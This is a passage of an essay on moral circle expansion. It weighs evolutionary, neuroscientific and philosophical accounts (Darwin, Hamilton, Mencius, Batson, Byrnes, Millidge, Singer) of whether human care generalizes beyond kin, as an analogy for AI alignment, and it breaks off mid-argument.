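# Moral circle expansion as evidence that human social instincts generalize well

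## The argument from the expanding moral circle

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society treats as morally important, usually to differing degrees. Most people put their own children near the centre, foreigners further out, and fish at the edge if they include them at all. Moral circle expansion happens when a person or society extends moral concern to a wider range of beings, or gives more weight to those already included. Writers have described such an expansion for more than 150 years but have not agreed on what caused it.

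On the usual account, human social instincts evolved to serve relatives and small groups. If those instincts now make people care about famine victims on another continent, or about caged hens, then care based on innate drives seems to carry over well to situations far from the ones that shaped it. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems goals people would endorse, find this encouraging.

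### Lecky and Darwin

The Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky used the image of an expanding circle in his 1869 history of European morals. He wrote that the "benevolent affections" at first embrace only the family, then a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity, and finally the animal world. Lecky was defending the idea that people have a natural perception of right and wrong against critics who pointed out that good Romans saw nothing wrong with gladiatorial shows. He answered that each age sets its own moral standard, usually a low one, but every age recognises movement towards benevolence as virtue. He also thought people are born with benevolent feelings much weaker than their selfish ones.

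Charles Darwin gave the idea its best-known form two years later in *The Descent of Man*. As small tribes join into larger communities, he wrote, "the simplest reason would tell each individual" to extend his social instincts and sympathies to every member of the nation, including those he has never met. After that, "only an artificial barrier" keeps his sympathies from extending to all nations and races. Sympathy for animals comes last. Darwin thought it seems to arise "incidentally" as sympathies grow more tender and extend more widely, and that once a few people practise it, it spreads through instruction, example and public opinion. *As Man Advances in Civilisation…* (Radick 2024) reprints the passage in full and traces its later history.

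That short passage mentions instinct, reason and social learning, so later writers who emphasize different ones have each been able to cite it in support. *The Cultural Evolution of Extended Benevolence* (2021) finds four stages in Darwin's wider account: animals acquire social instincts, including sympathy; they remember acting against those instincts and feel regret, which gives rise to conscience; language lets a community state its rules; and reason then extends sympathy beyond the community. Darwin did not think the instincts had spread unaided. In another passage he put the most weight on sympathies that habit, example, instruction and reflection had made more tender, and he treated reasoning and public opinion as a partial cause.

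Darwin also did not mean that everyone inside the circle counted equally, and a being can enter it and still count for very little. The same book predicts that the "civilised races" will almost certainly exterminate and replace the "savage" ones, and Radick observes that in Darwin's scheme, extending sympathy to others always meant extending it to those ranked lower. A shortened version of the passage reappeared in UNESCO's 1950 statement on race, and again in 2011 at the start of the last chapter of Steven Pinker's book on the decline of violence. By then readers took it as a statement about equals, a change Radick dates to the decades around 1900, when biologists began to give up ranking races.

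### Why care for strangers is a puzzle

Natural selection spreads a heritable trait when its bearers leave more descendants than their rivals. A disposition to help others at one's own expense ought therefore to die out, unless the help somehow comes back to the genes behind it. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when it does. Selection favours helping when

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper and b the benefit to the recipient, both counted in expected offspring, and r is their relatedness, roughly the chance that the recipient carries the same gene by common descent. The quantity that selection tends to increase is then inclusive fitness: an individual's genetic success counted through its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, through its effects on relatives.

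Suppose an act of help reduces the helper's expected number of children by one. Kin selection can favor the act only if it gives a full sibling (r = 0.5) more than two extra children, or a first cousin (r = 0.125) more than eight. For an unrelated stranger r is zero, so no benefit is large enough.

Reciprocal altruism, which Robert Trivers described in 1971, explains some of the remaining cases. Helping a non-relative can benefit the helper if the recipient is likely enough to return the favour. If a favour takes one unit from the helper and gives the recipient three, helping is worthwhile when the chance of an equal favour in return is better than one in three. This explains help given to neighbours and regular partners, but not to a traveller one will never meet again, or to a hen or a person born two centuries from now, who can return nothing.

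Reciprocity also fails in large groups. The anthropologists Boyd and Richerson explain why in *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies*. A reciprocator has to stop cooperating when others cheat, or the cheats prosper. In a large group somebody always cheats or blunders, so cooperation collapses, and it can hardly get started when reciprocators are rare. Punishing the cheats leaves the problem of who will punish them. In a battle of 300, one man who hangs back barely alters the outcome, but anyone who punishes him bears the whole burden of doing so.

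Hamilton's rule describes which dispositions spread, not what people who have them want. A father picks up a crying baby without estimating their genetic relatedness. Cues such as a cry, a face, infant proportions or long familiarity trigger his social drive, an innate source of motivation concerning others. For most of human history, such cues presumably accompanied kinship or a good chance of reciprocation. When they don't, the drive responds to the cue rather than to kinship or likely reciprocation. Care can therefore extend to beings that Hamilton's rule would exclude, and the argument from moral expansion relies on this possibility.

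### The argument in steps

Laid out in premises, the argument runs:

1. Human social drives evolved for life among kin and in small bands.
2. Human concern now reaches strangers, animals and people not yet born.
3. The social drives produced that reach.
4. The reach is robust: it persists when care is costly, under threat, unobserved, or backed by unequal power.
5. So drive-based care, meaning concern that rests on a social drive and not on an adopted principle or an enforced rule, generalizes well.

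Four competing explanations of the historical record differ over the argument's premises. People who think the drives themselves extended accept all four premises and must defend 3 and 4. Those who credit reasoning, as the philosopher Peter Singer does, amend premise 3 to say that instinct supplied some early concern and argument extended it to beings that stir little feeling. Those who credit culture and institutions also amend premise 3, and they add a condition to premise 4 because care sustained by norms and courts may last only as long as those norms and courts do. Others deny premise 2 because they think the boundary of concern has shifted to include some beings and exclude others, without any overall gain.

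Premise 1 gets the least attention, since all four camps can accept it. It still matters to the argument, because generalization is how a disposition formed in one range of situations behaves outside that range, and premise 1 specifies the range.

### What "well" could mean

The conclusion also leans on the word "well", which has at least three readings here.

Concern for distant strangers is a failure by the standard of inclusive fitness. Someone who gives a tenth of their income to unrelated children abroad gives up resources without helping anyone who shares their genes through recent descent. Boyd and Richerson describe roughly this view of modern cooperation as the mismatch hypothesis, which holds that motives that increased fitness in bands of 20 or 30 people now misfire in societies of millions.

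A second standard is whether the new case has the cues the drive responds to. If parental tenderness is a response to helplessness and infant features, then tenderness towards a puppy is the drive working normally. This standard is easy to meet, perhaps too easy, since a plush toy with large eyes meets it. Yet a suffering animal without a recognizable face, or a person who will live in 2300, may offer no such cues.

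The third standard is moral, and it asks whether care reaches the beings whose interests matter, in roughly the right measure. People who find the expansion encouraging have this standard in mind, and its results can differ sharply from those of the other two. Humans evolved to care far more for strangers than inclusive fitness would warrant, and from a moral point of view that surplus is good. But modern people approve of wide concern using moral views that their own drives, arguments and upbringing helped to form. Lecky responded to a version of this worry by saying that all ages agree on the direction of virtue. A critic can reply that any drift in values looks like progress to those at the end of it. The moral standard therefore needs some defence that does not appeal only to how things turned out.

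### Attitudes, behaviour and law

Premise 2 raises a measurement problem because "concern" can refer to what people feel and believe, what they do, or what their laws require. *The Cultural Evolution of Extended Benevolence* treats these three separately, and its examples show that they can be only loosely related.

A count of vegetarians could overstate concern for animals several times over, because people avoid meat for different reasons. In a 2002 telephone survey of 400 American vegetarians, 10% gave animal rights as their reason. In a 2012 survey of 145 American vegetarians aged 18 to 25, 67% gave ethics. The surveys differ in age group and probably in wording, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

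Laws can differ even more from what people feel. In 2000 the High Court of Kerala, in India, ruled that circus animals were entitled to a "dignified existence", and in 2005 Australia banned experiments on nonhuman apes that do not serve the ape's own interest. A few judges or legislators can make such changes while most of the public gives the matter no thought. Sympathy for a group also sometimes lasts for decades without any legal effect.

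The three measures are linked. The sociologist James Jasper collected questionnaires from over 300 people at two animal rights demonstrations in 1988, and 72% rated things they had read as very important in bringing them into the movement. Much of that literature carried pictures of animals in laboratories. Christian Welzel compared about 50 countries that the World Values Survey had polled at least twice over ten years or more. Where more people came to value free choice and equal opportunity, legal rights for citizens and for women were stronger at the end of the period. *The Cultural Evolution of Extended Benevolence* takes this as evidence that attitudes help to cause institutions. The correlation is strong, but growing wealth or earlier legal reform could explain both. The survey items also cover divorce, jobs for women and free speech, which concern fairness among fellow citizens more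 than care for outsiders, so a country could score very well on all of them and still close its borders.

Because premise 3 is a claim about motives, attitudes are the most direct evidence for the argument about drives, and laws are the least direct. A legislature may protect strangers out of sympathy, but it may also do so to meet a treaty obligation or as part of a bargain between parties.

### Did the instincts evolve only among kin?

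Evidence from present-day hunter-gatherers can help test Premise 1. Humans foraged for about 95% of the species' history, so researchers use present-day hunter-gatherers, with some caution, as a guide to the groups in which human instincts developed.

*Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure* (Hill, Walker and colleagues, 2011) analysed who lives with whom among 5,067 people in 32 foraging societies. The average band had about 28 adults. Both sons and daughters might stay or leave, adult brothers and sisters often lived together, and most members of a band were genetically unrelated to one another. Parents, children and siblings made up fewer than 10% of the people in a typical band, according to History News Network's *New View of How Humans Moved Away From Apes*. Hill and colleagues concluded that inclusive fitness cannot explain the extensive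 cooperation in such bands.

In *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*, Dyble, Migliano and colleagues (2021) built family trees for 15 camps of the Agta, foragers in the northern Philippines. They found that an adult's average relatedness to the other adults in camp was 0.074. Average relatedness within groups is 0.080 across 34 forager populations, compared with 0.34 among meerkats. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favors an act that reduces the actor's expected number of children by one only if it gives a randomly chosen Agta campmate more than 13 additional children, compared with about three for a meerkat.

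Average relatedness can mislead here because people do not help campmates at random. The Agta share most small food items within clusters of closely related households, and almost every adult has some kin tie to another adult in camp. In-laws also matter, because my sister's husband is not related to me but his future children with her will be. When Dyble and colleagues counted shared interest in the next generation this way, the figure for adult campmates doubled to 0.154, and the break-even benefit fell to between six and seven children. Kin selection can therefore still explain a fair amount of help inside a camp, and the strong conclusion of the 2011 study probably goes too far. The data do, however, rule out the idea that a band is a single extended family.

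Foragers also deal with many people outside their own camp. For *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates* (2014), Hill, Wood and colleagues asked Ache foragers in Paraguay and Hadza foragers in Tanzania about randomly chosen adults of the same sex from across their tribe, 1,201 pairs in total. Among the Ache, 87% had received meat from the other person at some point, over an average of 11 years. Among the Hadza, 26% had, over seven years. In about a fifth of pairs in each group, the person interviewed reported that the other had fed them when they were sick or injured. From these rates, the researchers estimated that a forager deals with more than 300 adults of the same sex in a lifetime, whereas a male chimpanzee interacts with around 20 other males. Including the other sex and children, the estimate implies a social world of about a thousand people.

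Ritual ties predicted contact within these networks better than genetic relatedness did on 11 of 13 questions for the Ache and on all 13 for the Hadza. An Ache adult, for example, owes lifelong support to the person who cut his umbilical cord. The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, because the Ache answers rely on memories of life before 1970 and Hadza who share a ritual must already have shared a camp. Even so, a drive that operated among these people could act on many non-relatives.

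Boyd and Richerson collect records of foragers cooperating on a still larger scale, in the hundreds, including between 350 and 600 people at a caribou drive near the Coppermine River in 1771 and perhaps 150 at a site in Colorado where hunters killed some 200 bison about 8,500 years ago. They infer that large-scale cooperation is an adaptation and that the mismatch hypothesis is wrong. They acknowledge that they looked for positive cases, as fossil hunters do, and that the evidence from Africa, where modern humans evolved, is thin.

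Much of the cooperation in their evidence consisted of waging war. Iñupiaq raiding parties in Alaska travelled up to 300 kilometres to attack villages of other Iñupiaq nations, and when a raid succeeded they usually killed everyone. Grueter (2026) reports in *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* that peace between groups was also common and that long-distance exchange of materials goes back at least 300,000 years, but finds that such friendliness depends heavily on circumstances. Trading partners also fought each other, and in a sample of 98 societies the threat of food shortage encouraged sharing between households but did not extend it beyond the community and relatives. Because joint hunting and trade benefit both sides, they are evidence of tolerance and an ability to cooperate, but only indirectly of concern for the other party's welfare.

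Premise 1 needs rewriting to reflect this evidence. Human social drives evolved among kin, unrelated campmates and a wider network of several hundred acquaintances, most of whom shared a language and might meet again. Outsiders could be partners or enemies. Kindness to an unrelated colleague is therefore close to the drives' ordinary use and gives the argument little support, though it would be impressive generalization if the drives had formed among 30 close relatives. Concern for people one will never meet is further from ancestral conditions, but news of them still involves human faces and voices. Animals and future generations lie well outside the ancestral network, since they could be neither campmates nor partners in exchange, so a claim of far-reaching generalization has to rest mostly on concern for them.

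## The case that the drives themselves extended

Anyone who accepts premise 3 as it stands has to explain how a feeling that evolved among children and campmates can extend to a caged hen. Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE, worked on a version of this problem, although his aim was to reform a king.

### Mencius, the child and the ox

Mencius argued that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion. He said this feeling would not come from a wish to please the child's parents or to earn a good name among the neighbours. The translation quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Mencius also rules out dislike of the sound of the child's cries, but the Wabash Center's translation has fear of criticism instead. The difference matters because someone who saves a child to stop the noise is only relieving his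 own discomfort, and psychologists still work to separate that motive from real concern.

The well example shows only that a feeling exists. Mencius called such feelings "sprouts" of virtue, which everyone has but which appear only now and then. His story of the king and the ox is about making a sprout grow. King Xuan of Qi saw a man leading an ox past his hall to be slaughtered so that its blood could consecrate a bell. He could not bear the animal's frightened look, which reminded him of an innocent person on the way to execution, and he told the man to use a sheep instead. Mencius pointed out that the king had seen the ox but not the sheep. Meanwhile, the king was ignoring his own subjects, who were suffering under his wars and taxes. Mencius urged him to extend to them what he had felt for the ox.

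The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy analyses extension as starting from a case in which a person already notices suffering, feels compassion and acts. It ends when the person does all three in a similar case that used to leave them unmoved. Agreeing that the cases are alike is not enough. A king who agreed that peasants suffer as oxen do, but then raised their taxes, would not have extended his compassion to them.

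Lecky and Darwin expected sympathy to reach animals last, but King Xuan felt it for an ox before he felt it for his own people, because the ox was in front of him. If compassion depends on what a person sees, it doesn't have to spread outward in rings.

Mencius thought that for extension to happen, most people first needed enough food and safety, then an ethical education. The highest virtue also took long personal effort. He held that someone who develops the sprouts can care for everyone "within the four seas" (in the Wabash Center's translation), while someone who neglects them cannot even look after his own parents.

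Mencius thought compassion could reach anyone, but that it reaches family first and most strongly, and he did not think people should care for everyone equally. The followers of the philosopher Mozi argued for impartial caring, a form of what psychologists now call universalism, which gives socially distant people the same weight as close ones. Mozi admitted that people were not naturally inclined to care this way, but he thought rulers could reshape motives almost at will. He gave the example of a king of Chu who admired slender waists, and whose people cut down to one meal a day until they could hardly walk. Mencius answered by asking whether a Mohist really felt the same affection for a neighbour's baby as for his own nephew.

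### Care for offspring as the source

Some psychologists now think compassion for strangers began as care for offspring, which would make a child in danger a natural example. The psychologist Daniel Batson has spent decades studying empathic concern, also called sympathy or compassion, a feeling for someone in need that moves people to help. He and others have tested whether people who feel it ultimately want to improve the other person's welfare or are always seeking some benefit for themselves. He considers the evidence for the unselfish explanation quite strong.

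Batson, in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), traces concern for strangers to parental nurturance and doubts that inclusive fitness, reciprocity or competition between groups can explain it. Human parents work out what a child needs, now and later, and adjust their behavior to fit, rather than just reacting to a cry. Batson thinks a motive this flexible can generalize well beyond a person's own children, and he takes affection for pets as a sign that it extends to other species.

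The neuroscientist Stephanie Preston supplied much of the biology in *The Origins of Altruism in Offspring Care* (2013). She compared human helping with the way a rodent carries a stray pup back to the nest. Both responses grow stronger when the one in need is vulnerable and visibly distressed. They also involve a conflict between approaching and avoiding, and draw on the hormone oxytocin and the brain's reward circuits. Animals other than the mother retrieve pups too, so the response was never strictly limited to a parent's own young. Preston's model also suggests that if people respond best to an urgent need they know how to meet, the slow and abstract needs of people born two centuries from now should move them much less.

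Batson tested the parental account against an older idea, that people feel for others because they see them as similar to themselves. In an experiment he published with Lishner, Cook and Sawyer in 2005, undergraduate women read a pilot article for a student newspaper at the University of Kansas. In it, a volunteer described helping Kayla do rehabilitation exercises after a badly broken leg. Each reader got the same story, except that Kayla was either a student, a small child, a dog or a puppy. The readers rated how similar Kayla was to themselves and how much empathic concern they felt.

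| Kayla in the article | Empathic concern (1 = not at all, 7 = extremely) |
|---|---|
| 20-year-old student | 4.25 |
| 3-year-old child | 5.42 |
| 5-year-old dog | 5.22 |
| 4-month-old puppy | 4.84 |

The women felt significantly less concern for the student than for the 3-year-old child, the dog or the puppy, even though they rated the student as more like themselves than the child and far more so than either animal. If similarity had produced the concern, the student would have come first and the animals last. The child and the animals have little in common except that people look after them.

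The result counts strongly against perceived similarity as the main source of concern, but it supports the parental account less firmly. The puppy scored lower than the adult dog, which is hard to explain if infant features drive concern. Batson answers that a pet of any age is like a child to its owner. The readers may also have judged that a 20-year-old could manage her own recovery, in which case the scores partly reflect helplessness. That would still fit Preston's model, in which vulnerability strengthens the response. The experiment measured only what young women at one university said they felt, and they might not act on their concern for a dog in a newspaper story.

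In a published exchange with Batson, the primatologist Frans de Waal accepted that the mechanism may have begun in parental care, but argued that its use on unrelated adults must have brought some survival advantage, or selection would have removed it. Batson replied that selection against it only had to be too weak to remove it. He pointed to Sarah Hrdy's work on early humans, among whom adults other than the parents helped to feed and care for children. Today's forager camps make this plausible, since most adults in them live among children who are not their own. Tenderness that excluded every unrelated child would have been poorly suited to living in such a group.

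De Waal also held that concern for others starts with identification, in which their situation partly becomes one's own. He cited mice that grow more sensitive to pain after seeing another mouse in pain, but only if the two know each other. Batson answered that people can feel for someone without feeling as that person does, as when they are moved by an unconscious accident victim.

### Misfiring rules and cues of need

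In *The God Delusion* (2006), Richard Dawkins gave the best-known description of how such a drive could reach strangers. Natural selection, he wrote, equips brains with rules of thumb. A bird that feeds whatever gapes and squawks in its nest will normally feed its own chicks, but it will also feed a cuckoo. Dawkins suggested that human kindness misfires in a similar way. Our ancestors lived in small groups where most of the people they met were relatives or could return a favour, so a general rule of kindness helped spread their genes, and people still follow it in cities full of strangers. He compared this to sexual desire, which persists in couples who use contraception, and called both misfirings "blessed, precious mistakes".

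Dawkins suggests that kindness to strangers is a misfiring of instincts that evolved in small groups, but it is a mistake only by the standard of inclusive fitness. His suggestion is a form of the mismatch hypothesis, which Boyd and Richerson reject, and evidence from forager camps counts against his picture of the ancestral group. Part of his idea still holds, because a rule that formed among several hundred acquaintances goes beyond its original purpose when it leads people to care about a stranger on television or a hen.

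*The ecological rationality of helping others* (Sznycer, Delton and colleagues, 2019) tests one possible rule for helping. It starts from the fact that strangers who met in ancestral conditions were more likely to meet again than strangers in a modern city. Someone who turned away a good long-term partner could therefore lose far more than someone who helped a person who never reciprocated. If helping uses up one unit and a lasting partnership brings 20, helping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a partnership is better than one in 20. It is even more worthwhile when the other person is in need, because spare food that is worth little to a lucky hunter can save someone who is starving. In a study of the Shiwiar of Ecuador, who hunt and garden, 60% of the sample would have died without help from others during illness, injury or shortage.

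In three laboratory experiments, people decided how much of their own money to give up for a stranger they believed they had met over a computer network. The researchers varied the stranger's need and willingness to make sacrifices for the participant, and participants gave more when either was higher. In some cases, though, they ignored need and responded only to willingness.

This finding distinguishes two kinds of drive. The motive to find cooperative partners can extend to any human being who might show goodwill, but not to hens or future people, who cannot return it. Parental care does not depend on getting anything back, since infants cannot repay it. Concern that reaches beyond possible partners must therefore rest on something closer to parental care, or on something outside the drives.

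### Byrnes's model of compassion

Batson's readers felt tenderness for a puppy they had only read about on a newspaper page. No evolved detector responds to the printed word "puppy", so something must connect what people learn with what they innately care about. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain for clues to how machines might come to care about people, offers a hypothesis about that connection in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

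Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns from experience (mainly the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum) and an innate part with genetically specified circuits (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem). The innate part holds the drives and sends out the reward signals that make things feel good or bad. The learning part builds concepts, such as "Zoe is upset", from unlabeled patterns of neural activity. Genes cannot specify "feel bad when Zoe is upset" because they contain no information about which neurons will represent Zoe.

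Byrnes's solution begins with crude innate detectors, brainstem circuits that respond to faces, voices, a human gait and certain kinds of touch. When one fires, it raises an internal flag that he labels "thinking of a conspecific" (a conspecific is a member of one's own species).

A learned model then trains on that flag, using the contents of the person's thoughts to predict when the detectors will fire. Once trained, it can raise the flag on its own, so thinking about an absent friend has some of the effect of seeing her. Byrnes illustrates this with fear of spiders. People are born with a detector for skittering shapes, but they also shudder when someone tells them there is a spider behind them.

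The flag alone doesn't indicate how Zoe feels. Byrnes proposes that when it goes up, the brain briefly stops attending to its own bodily state. Any feeling active in the cortex at that moment is then likely to be one the person associates with Zoe. A predictor that learned from the person's own stress then responds to Zoe's stress too.

Two further settings turn this reading into a motive. One registers whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy, and the other how much the encounter seems to matter. The result can be written roughly as a product, although Byrnes does not put it this way:

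reward = P × F × A × V

P is 1 when the flag is up and 0 when it is down. F runs from +1 for a friend to −1 for an enemy. A is the importance of the encounter, and V is how good or bad the other person seems to feel. If a friend is suffering, F is positive and V is negative, so the reward is negative and seeing it hurts. If an enemy is suffering, both are negative and the reward is positive, so the same circuit produces both compassion and spite.

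Compassion can fail at any of these factors. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes writes that a person may not think about the sufferer at all, may see an automaton instead of a person, may see an enemy or somebody unimportant, or may wrongly believe that the sufferer is fine. He adds that compassion itself gives people a reason to fail in these ways, because another's pain is unpleasant to think about and looking away ends the unpleasantness as surely as helping does. The circuit also errs in the other direction, as when someone worries about a teddy bear's welfare.

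Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors. He feels "pretty good" about his account of how the brain reads other people's feelings, but describes the compassion circuit itself as speculative and oversimplified at best. He can only guess where in the hypothalamus the flag might be. The model is a proposal about how such a drive could work and has not yet been tested directly.

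### The button and the aliens

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes uses a thought experiment to show how far such a drive could reach. An all-powerful being offers him a button. On the first day, pressing it would spare 100,000 people from HIV but put a speck of dust in the eye of an alien who lives too far away to ever exchange signals with Earth. He presses it. The offers get worse each day. By the tenth day, the button would destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse. He refuses, even though no one would ever know what he chose.

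Byrnes explains the refusal by saying that the mere thought of the aliens' suffering produces a negative reward. He feels displeasure, which he describes as being as real and immediate as stubbing a toe. By contrast, a learner whose rewards depended only on outward events should press more readily every day, because each press brings a benefit and no punishment.

That leaves the question of why the displeasure does not fade. The aliens have no faces and communicate by gurgling, so even at close range they would set off none of the innate detectors. In an ordinary learning system, the learned model would correct itself towards what the detectors report:

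new output = old output + learning rate × (detector signal − old output)

Suppose the thought of a suffering alien makes the model respond with strength 0.8, while the detectors output 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the response falls to about 0.28 after ten such thoughts and 0.03 after thirty, so someone who kept thinking about absent beings would soon stop caring about them.

Byrnes hypothesizes that the learning rate drops to zero when the senses detect no other person. The model still responds to thoughts but no longer learns from them, so its response stays at 0.8. People can therefore learn what compassion is from those around them without unlearning it when they think about someone absent. Evolution could have favored such a pause, because without it people would gradually learn to betray any friend who was out of sight.

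If this is right, it removes one obstacle to the argument from moral expansion. Concern for the unborn looked hard to explain because people cannot see their faces or hear their voices. On Byrnes's account, people can still care about the unborn, and about fish, as long as they think of them as beings who can suffer.

One reader objected that at least 1 to 5% of people would keep pressing the button, and that fear of being caught does more than compassion to restrain the rest. Byrnes largely agreed. He offers human kindness as an "existence proof", meaning evidence that a mind can care in this way, and makes no claim about how many people do. An imagined refusal is also not good evidence of what people would do with a real button. The example explains how concern could extend without limit, but premise 3 also requires that concern did extend this way often enough to change history.

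### Could empathy arise without a dedicated drive?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has suggested that this machinery may be unnecessary. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), which he calls "pretty speculative", he argues that empathy begins as a by-product of how brains learn.

A brain can experience only a tiny share of possible situations, so it has to estimate how rewarding the others would be. Millidge calls the part that makes these estimates a learned reward model. It gives similar values to situations that the brain represents similarly. An efficient brain uses much the same representation for "I am in pain" and "she is in pain", because keeping separate, complete sets of concepts for oneself and for others would take about twice the storage and twice the experience to learn. The reward model therefore treats her pain as somewhat bad, even if it learned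 only from selfish rewards. Evolution can later strengthen the effect towards children or suppress it towards rivals.

Millidge supports his theory with evidence from animals. Rats, for example, will forgo food if the lever that delivers it also gives another rat a painful shock. His theory also predicts that people feel most for those most like themselves, and that empathy weakens with evolutionary distance. Batson's newspaper experiment counts against the first prediction, because participants felt least for the person they found most similar. Millidge could reply that similarity between neural representations is not the same as the similarity people report.

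Byrnes argues in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the effect would not last. A child who loves tofu may expect to love feta because they look alike, but the child learns from the first bite whether that is true, and adults have independent opinions of the two. Similarly, a brain might at first predict some pleasure from watching a friend eat, but no taste follows, and the error corrects the prediction. Byrnes thinks such spillover may happen briefly in early childhood and then vanish. Adults do care about others, so some evolved mechanism must protect their concern from correction. In his own model, the pause in learning provides this protection.

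Millidge had already answered a version of this objection. He replied that people do lose some empathy with experience and grow used to sights that once upset them. Where empathy lasts, he suggested, the brain may pass the signal to another process that checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and issues a reward accordingly. He concedes a good deal here, because this is the kind of extra mechanism that Byrnes says is necessary. Byrnes accepts that the overlap between thoughts of oneself and of others is real and may be one of the ingredients evolution used.

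Both accounts remain hypotheses, but Byrnes has the stronger argument, because similarity between representations explains only how concern might start, not why it lasts. The dispute also affects premise 3. If spillover were enough to explain wide concern, that concern would be a product of learning in general and would owe little to social drives in particular.

*Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (*Psychological Science*, 2025) suggests another way that learning could attach value to other people's feelings. In four online studies with 1,500 American adults, each participant won or lost money depending on another person's mental state. The other person's happiness predicted a gain for some participants and a loss for others. Those who had gained when the other person was happy later reported more empathy for that person in new situations. The learned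 values also influenced participants' choices about whether to help.

The participants came to value happiness itself, an abstract state, rather than just a particular smile, so what they learned could carry over to new situations. Foragers would have learned the same thing constantly, because where people share meat, one person's good day means food for others. They would also have learned that a rival's good day was bad for them. But the experiments showed carry-over only to the same person in new circumstances, which is a much shorter step than from a campmate to a foreigner or a hen. Such learning can explain why people value the happiness of those whose fortunes they share. To explain concern for everyone else, an account based on drives still needs something like Byrnes's detector.

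### When culture supplies the cues

The main objection to this approach is that human drives have hardly changed in the past few thousand years, while the range of human concern has changed a great deal, and a constant cannot by itself explain a change. If a drive responds to cues, then whatever controls the cues determines where compassion goes, and much of that control is cultural.

Culture can supply cues for empathy that nature does not. Batson and colleagues (1997) mention an experiment by Shelton and Rogers in which people who were led to empathize with whales became more willing to help save them. The film *Free Willy*, about a boy who befriends a captive orca, had a similar effect on a larger scale. In its first weekend, it prompted 40,000 calls about joining a whale protection campaign. Few of the callers can have met a whale, but the film had shown them one with a name, a personality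 and a friend.

Culture can also weaken a response to someone in plain view. *Empathy-motivated helping* (2006) reports two laboratory experiments in which empathy did more to increase people's willingness to help when the person in need belonged to their own group. The first used real cultural groups. The second found the same pattern in groups the experimenters had created, so this bias does not require a long history of hostility. Millidge describes a brain-imaging study of Israeli Jewish and Palestinian Arab adolescents that suggests how this may happen. Both groups showed an early burst of empathy for people on either side, then their response to the other side fell while their response to their own side grew. The drive seems to have reacted before learned loyalties overrode it.

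Byrnes's model is compatible with all of this, which is a strength of the model but weakens the case for premise 3. Parents, priests and newspapers can all influence whether people see a stranger as a friend or an enemy, and whether they think about the stranger at all. Millidge goes further and attributes much of the most important part of morality to culture and deliberate reasoning.

Those who credit the drives can answer that culture still depends on them. In his replies to readers, Byrnes grants that social norms can be almost arbitrary, and that people will adopt whatever the people they admire approve of. But he argues that innate drives steadily influence those norms, so some catch on more easily than others over time. He points out that no movement campaigns about whether trees have an odd or even number of leaves. Successful causes appeal to things people already find moving, such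 as compassion, justice or indignation. A film about a lonely whale can prompt a flood of phone calls because viewers already respond to loneliness.

This answer makes the drives necessary but not sufficient. Byrnes thinks xenophobia also draws on "a real innate force of human nature", so a preacher who wants his congregation to hate foreigners can appeal to an innate drive too. The drives alone therefore cannot explain why compassion sometimes won.

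## First reply: reasoning extended concern

In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer (1981) credits argument for the cases where compassion overcame hostility. He thinks people who had to justify themselves to one another arrived at reasons that covered far more beings than their social drives did.

### From a quarrel over nuts to equal consideration

Singer starts with a small band of early humans who already help one another. Parents look after their children, and siblings help each other to a lesser extent. Reciprocal altruism adds gratitude towards helpers and hostility towards cheats. All of this could also be true of clever apes.

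Once band members can talk, they can ask each other, "Why did you do that?" A dog can growl at one stranger and wag its tail at another without defending the difference. But a woman who says that she may take other people's nuts and nobody may take hers has to explain why the two cases differ. "Because it benefits me" will not persuade the rest of the band, so she needs a reason that does not depend on who she is. She might say that her skill as a warrior entitles her to a bigger share. This reason may be self-serving, but it commits her to giving the same share to any equally good warrior and to accepting less when her own skill declines.

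Within the group, this requirement rules out special treatment for "me", "my relatives" or "my village". Duties to kin survive only in the form that everybody may favour their own. Someone who accepts all this but still puts her own society above others holds two beliefs at once:

1. I cannot justify an act merely by saying that it benefits me, my kin or my village.
2. I can justify an act merely by saying that it benefits my society.

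Singer thinks that people who reason about this pair will give up the second belief, and that the same question then arises about race and species. He arrives at the principle of equal consideration of interests, which gives similar interests the same weight whoever has them. A mouse has no interest in education, but its interest in avoiding pain counts as much as a person's similar interest. He applies the principle only to sentient beings, those that can suffer or enjoy, because there is nothing to imagine when someone tries to imagine being a felled tree.

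The reasoning also covers people not yet born. In a later lecture, *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) describes a movement of people who try to do the most good they can and who discount future lives only for uncertainty. People can follow that argument without picturing the face of someone living in 2300, which gives the reasoning account an advantage over any account that relies on cues.

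Singer's historical examples illustrate his account more than they test it. An Athenian epitaph from the fifth century BCE praises a man who killed seven enemies, then says he brought sorrow to no one on earth. Plato later argued that Greeks at war should stop enslaving other Greeks, though they could go on enslaving everyone else. The French state used to confiscate foreigners' property when they died. The revolutionary assembly abolished the practice in 1790 in the name of human brotherhood, Napoleon's code limited the reform to citizens of countries that treated French citizens the same way, and France dropped that condition in 1819. The principle of brotherhood outlasted the demand for reciprocity, as Singer's account would predict, although merchants and investors had their own reasons to want the reform.

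### The escalator

Singer compares beginning to reason with stepping onto an escalator that leads upward and out of sight. People choose to get on, but they can't choose how far it takes them. His main example is counting, which people first used for practical purposes such as keeping records with notched sticks or dividing a haul of nuts. Their successors discovered fractions, then geometry, then numbers such as the square root of two that can't be written as fractions. Natural selection explains why humans can count, but the rest of mathematics follows from the logic of number.

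He also uses the image to explain why biology alone would have stopped the expansion. Suppose that concern had widened only because people's benevolent feelings grew, as the sociologist Edward Westermarck believed. By Hamilton's rule, selection should then have removed the feeling. Reasoning is different because it helps people find food and avoid danger. If the same ability also lets them see the case for wider concern, the two survive together as long as

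B > C

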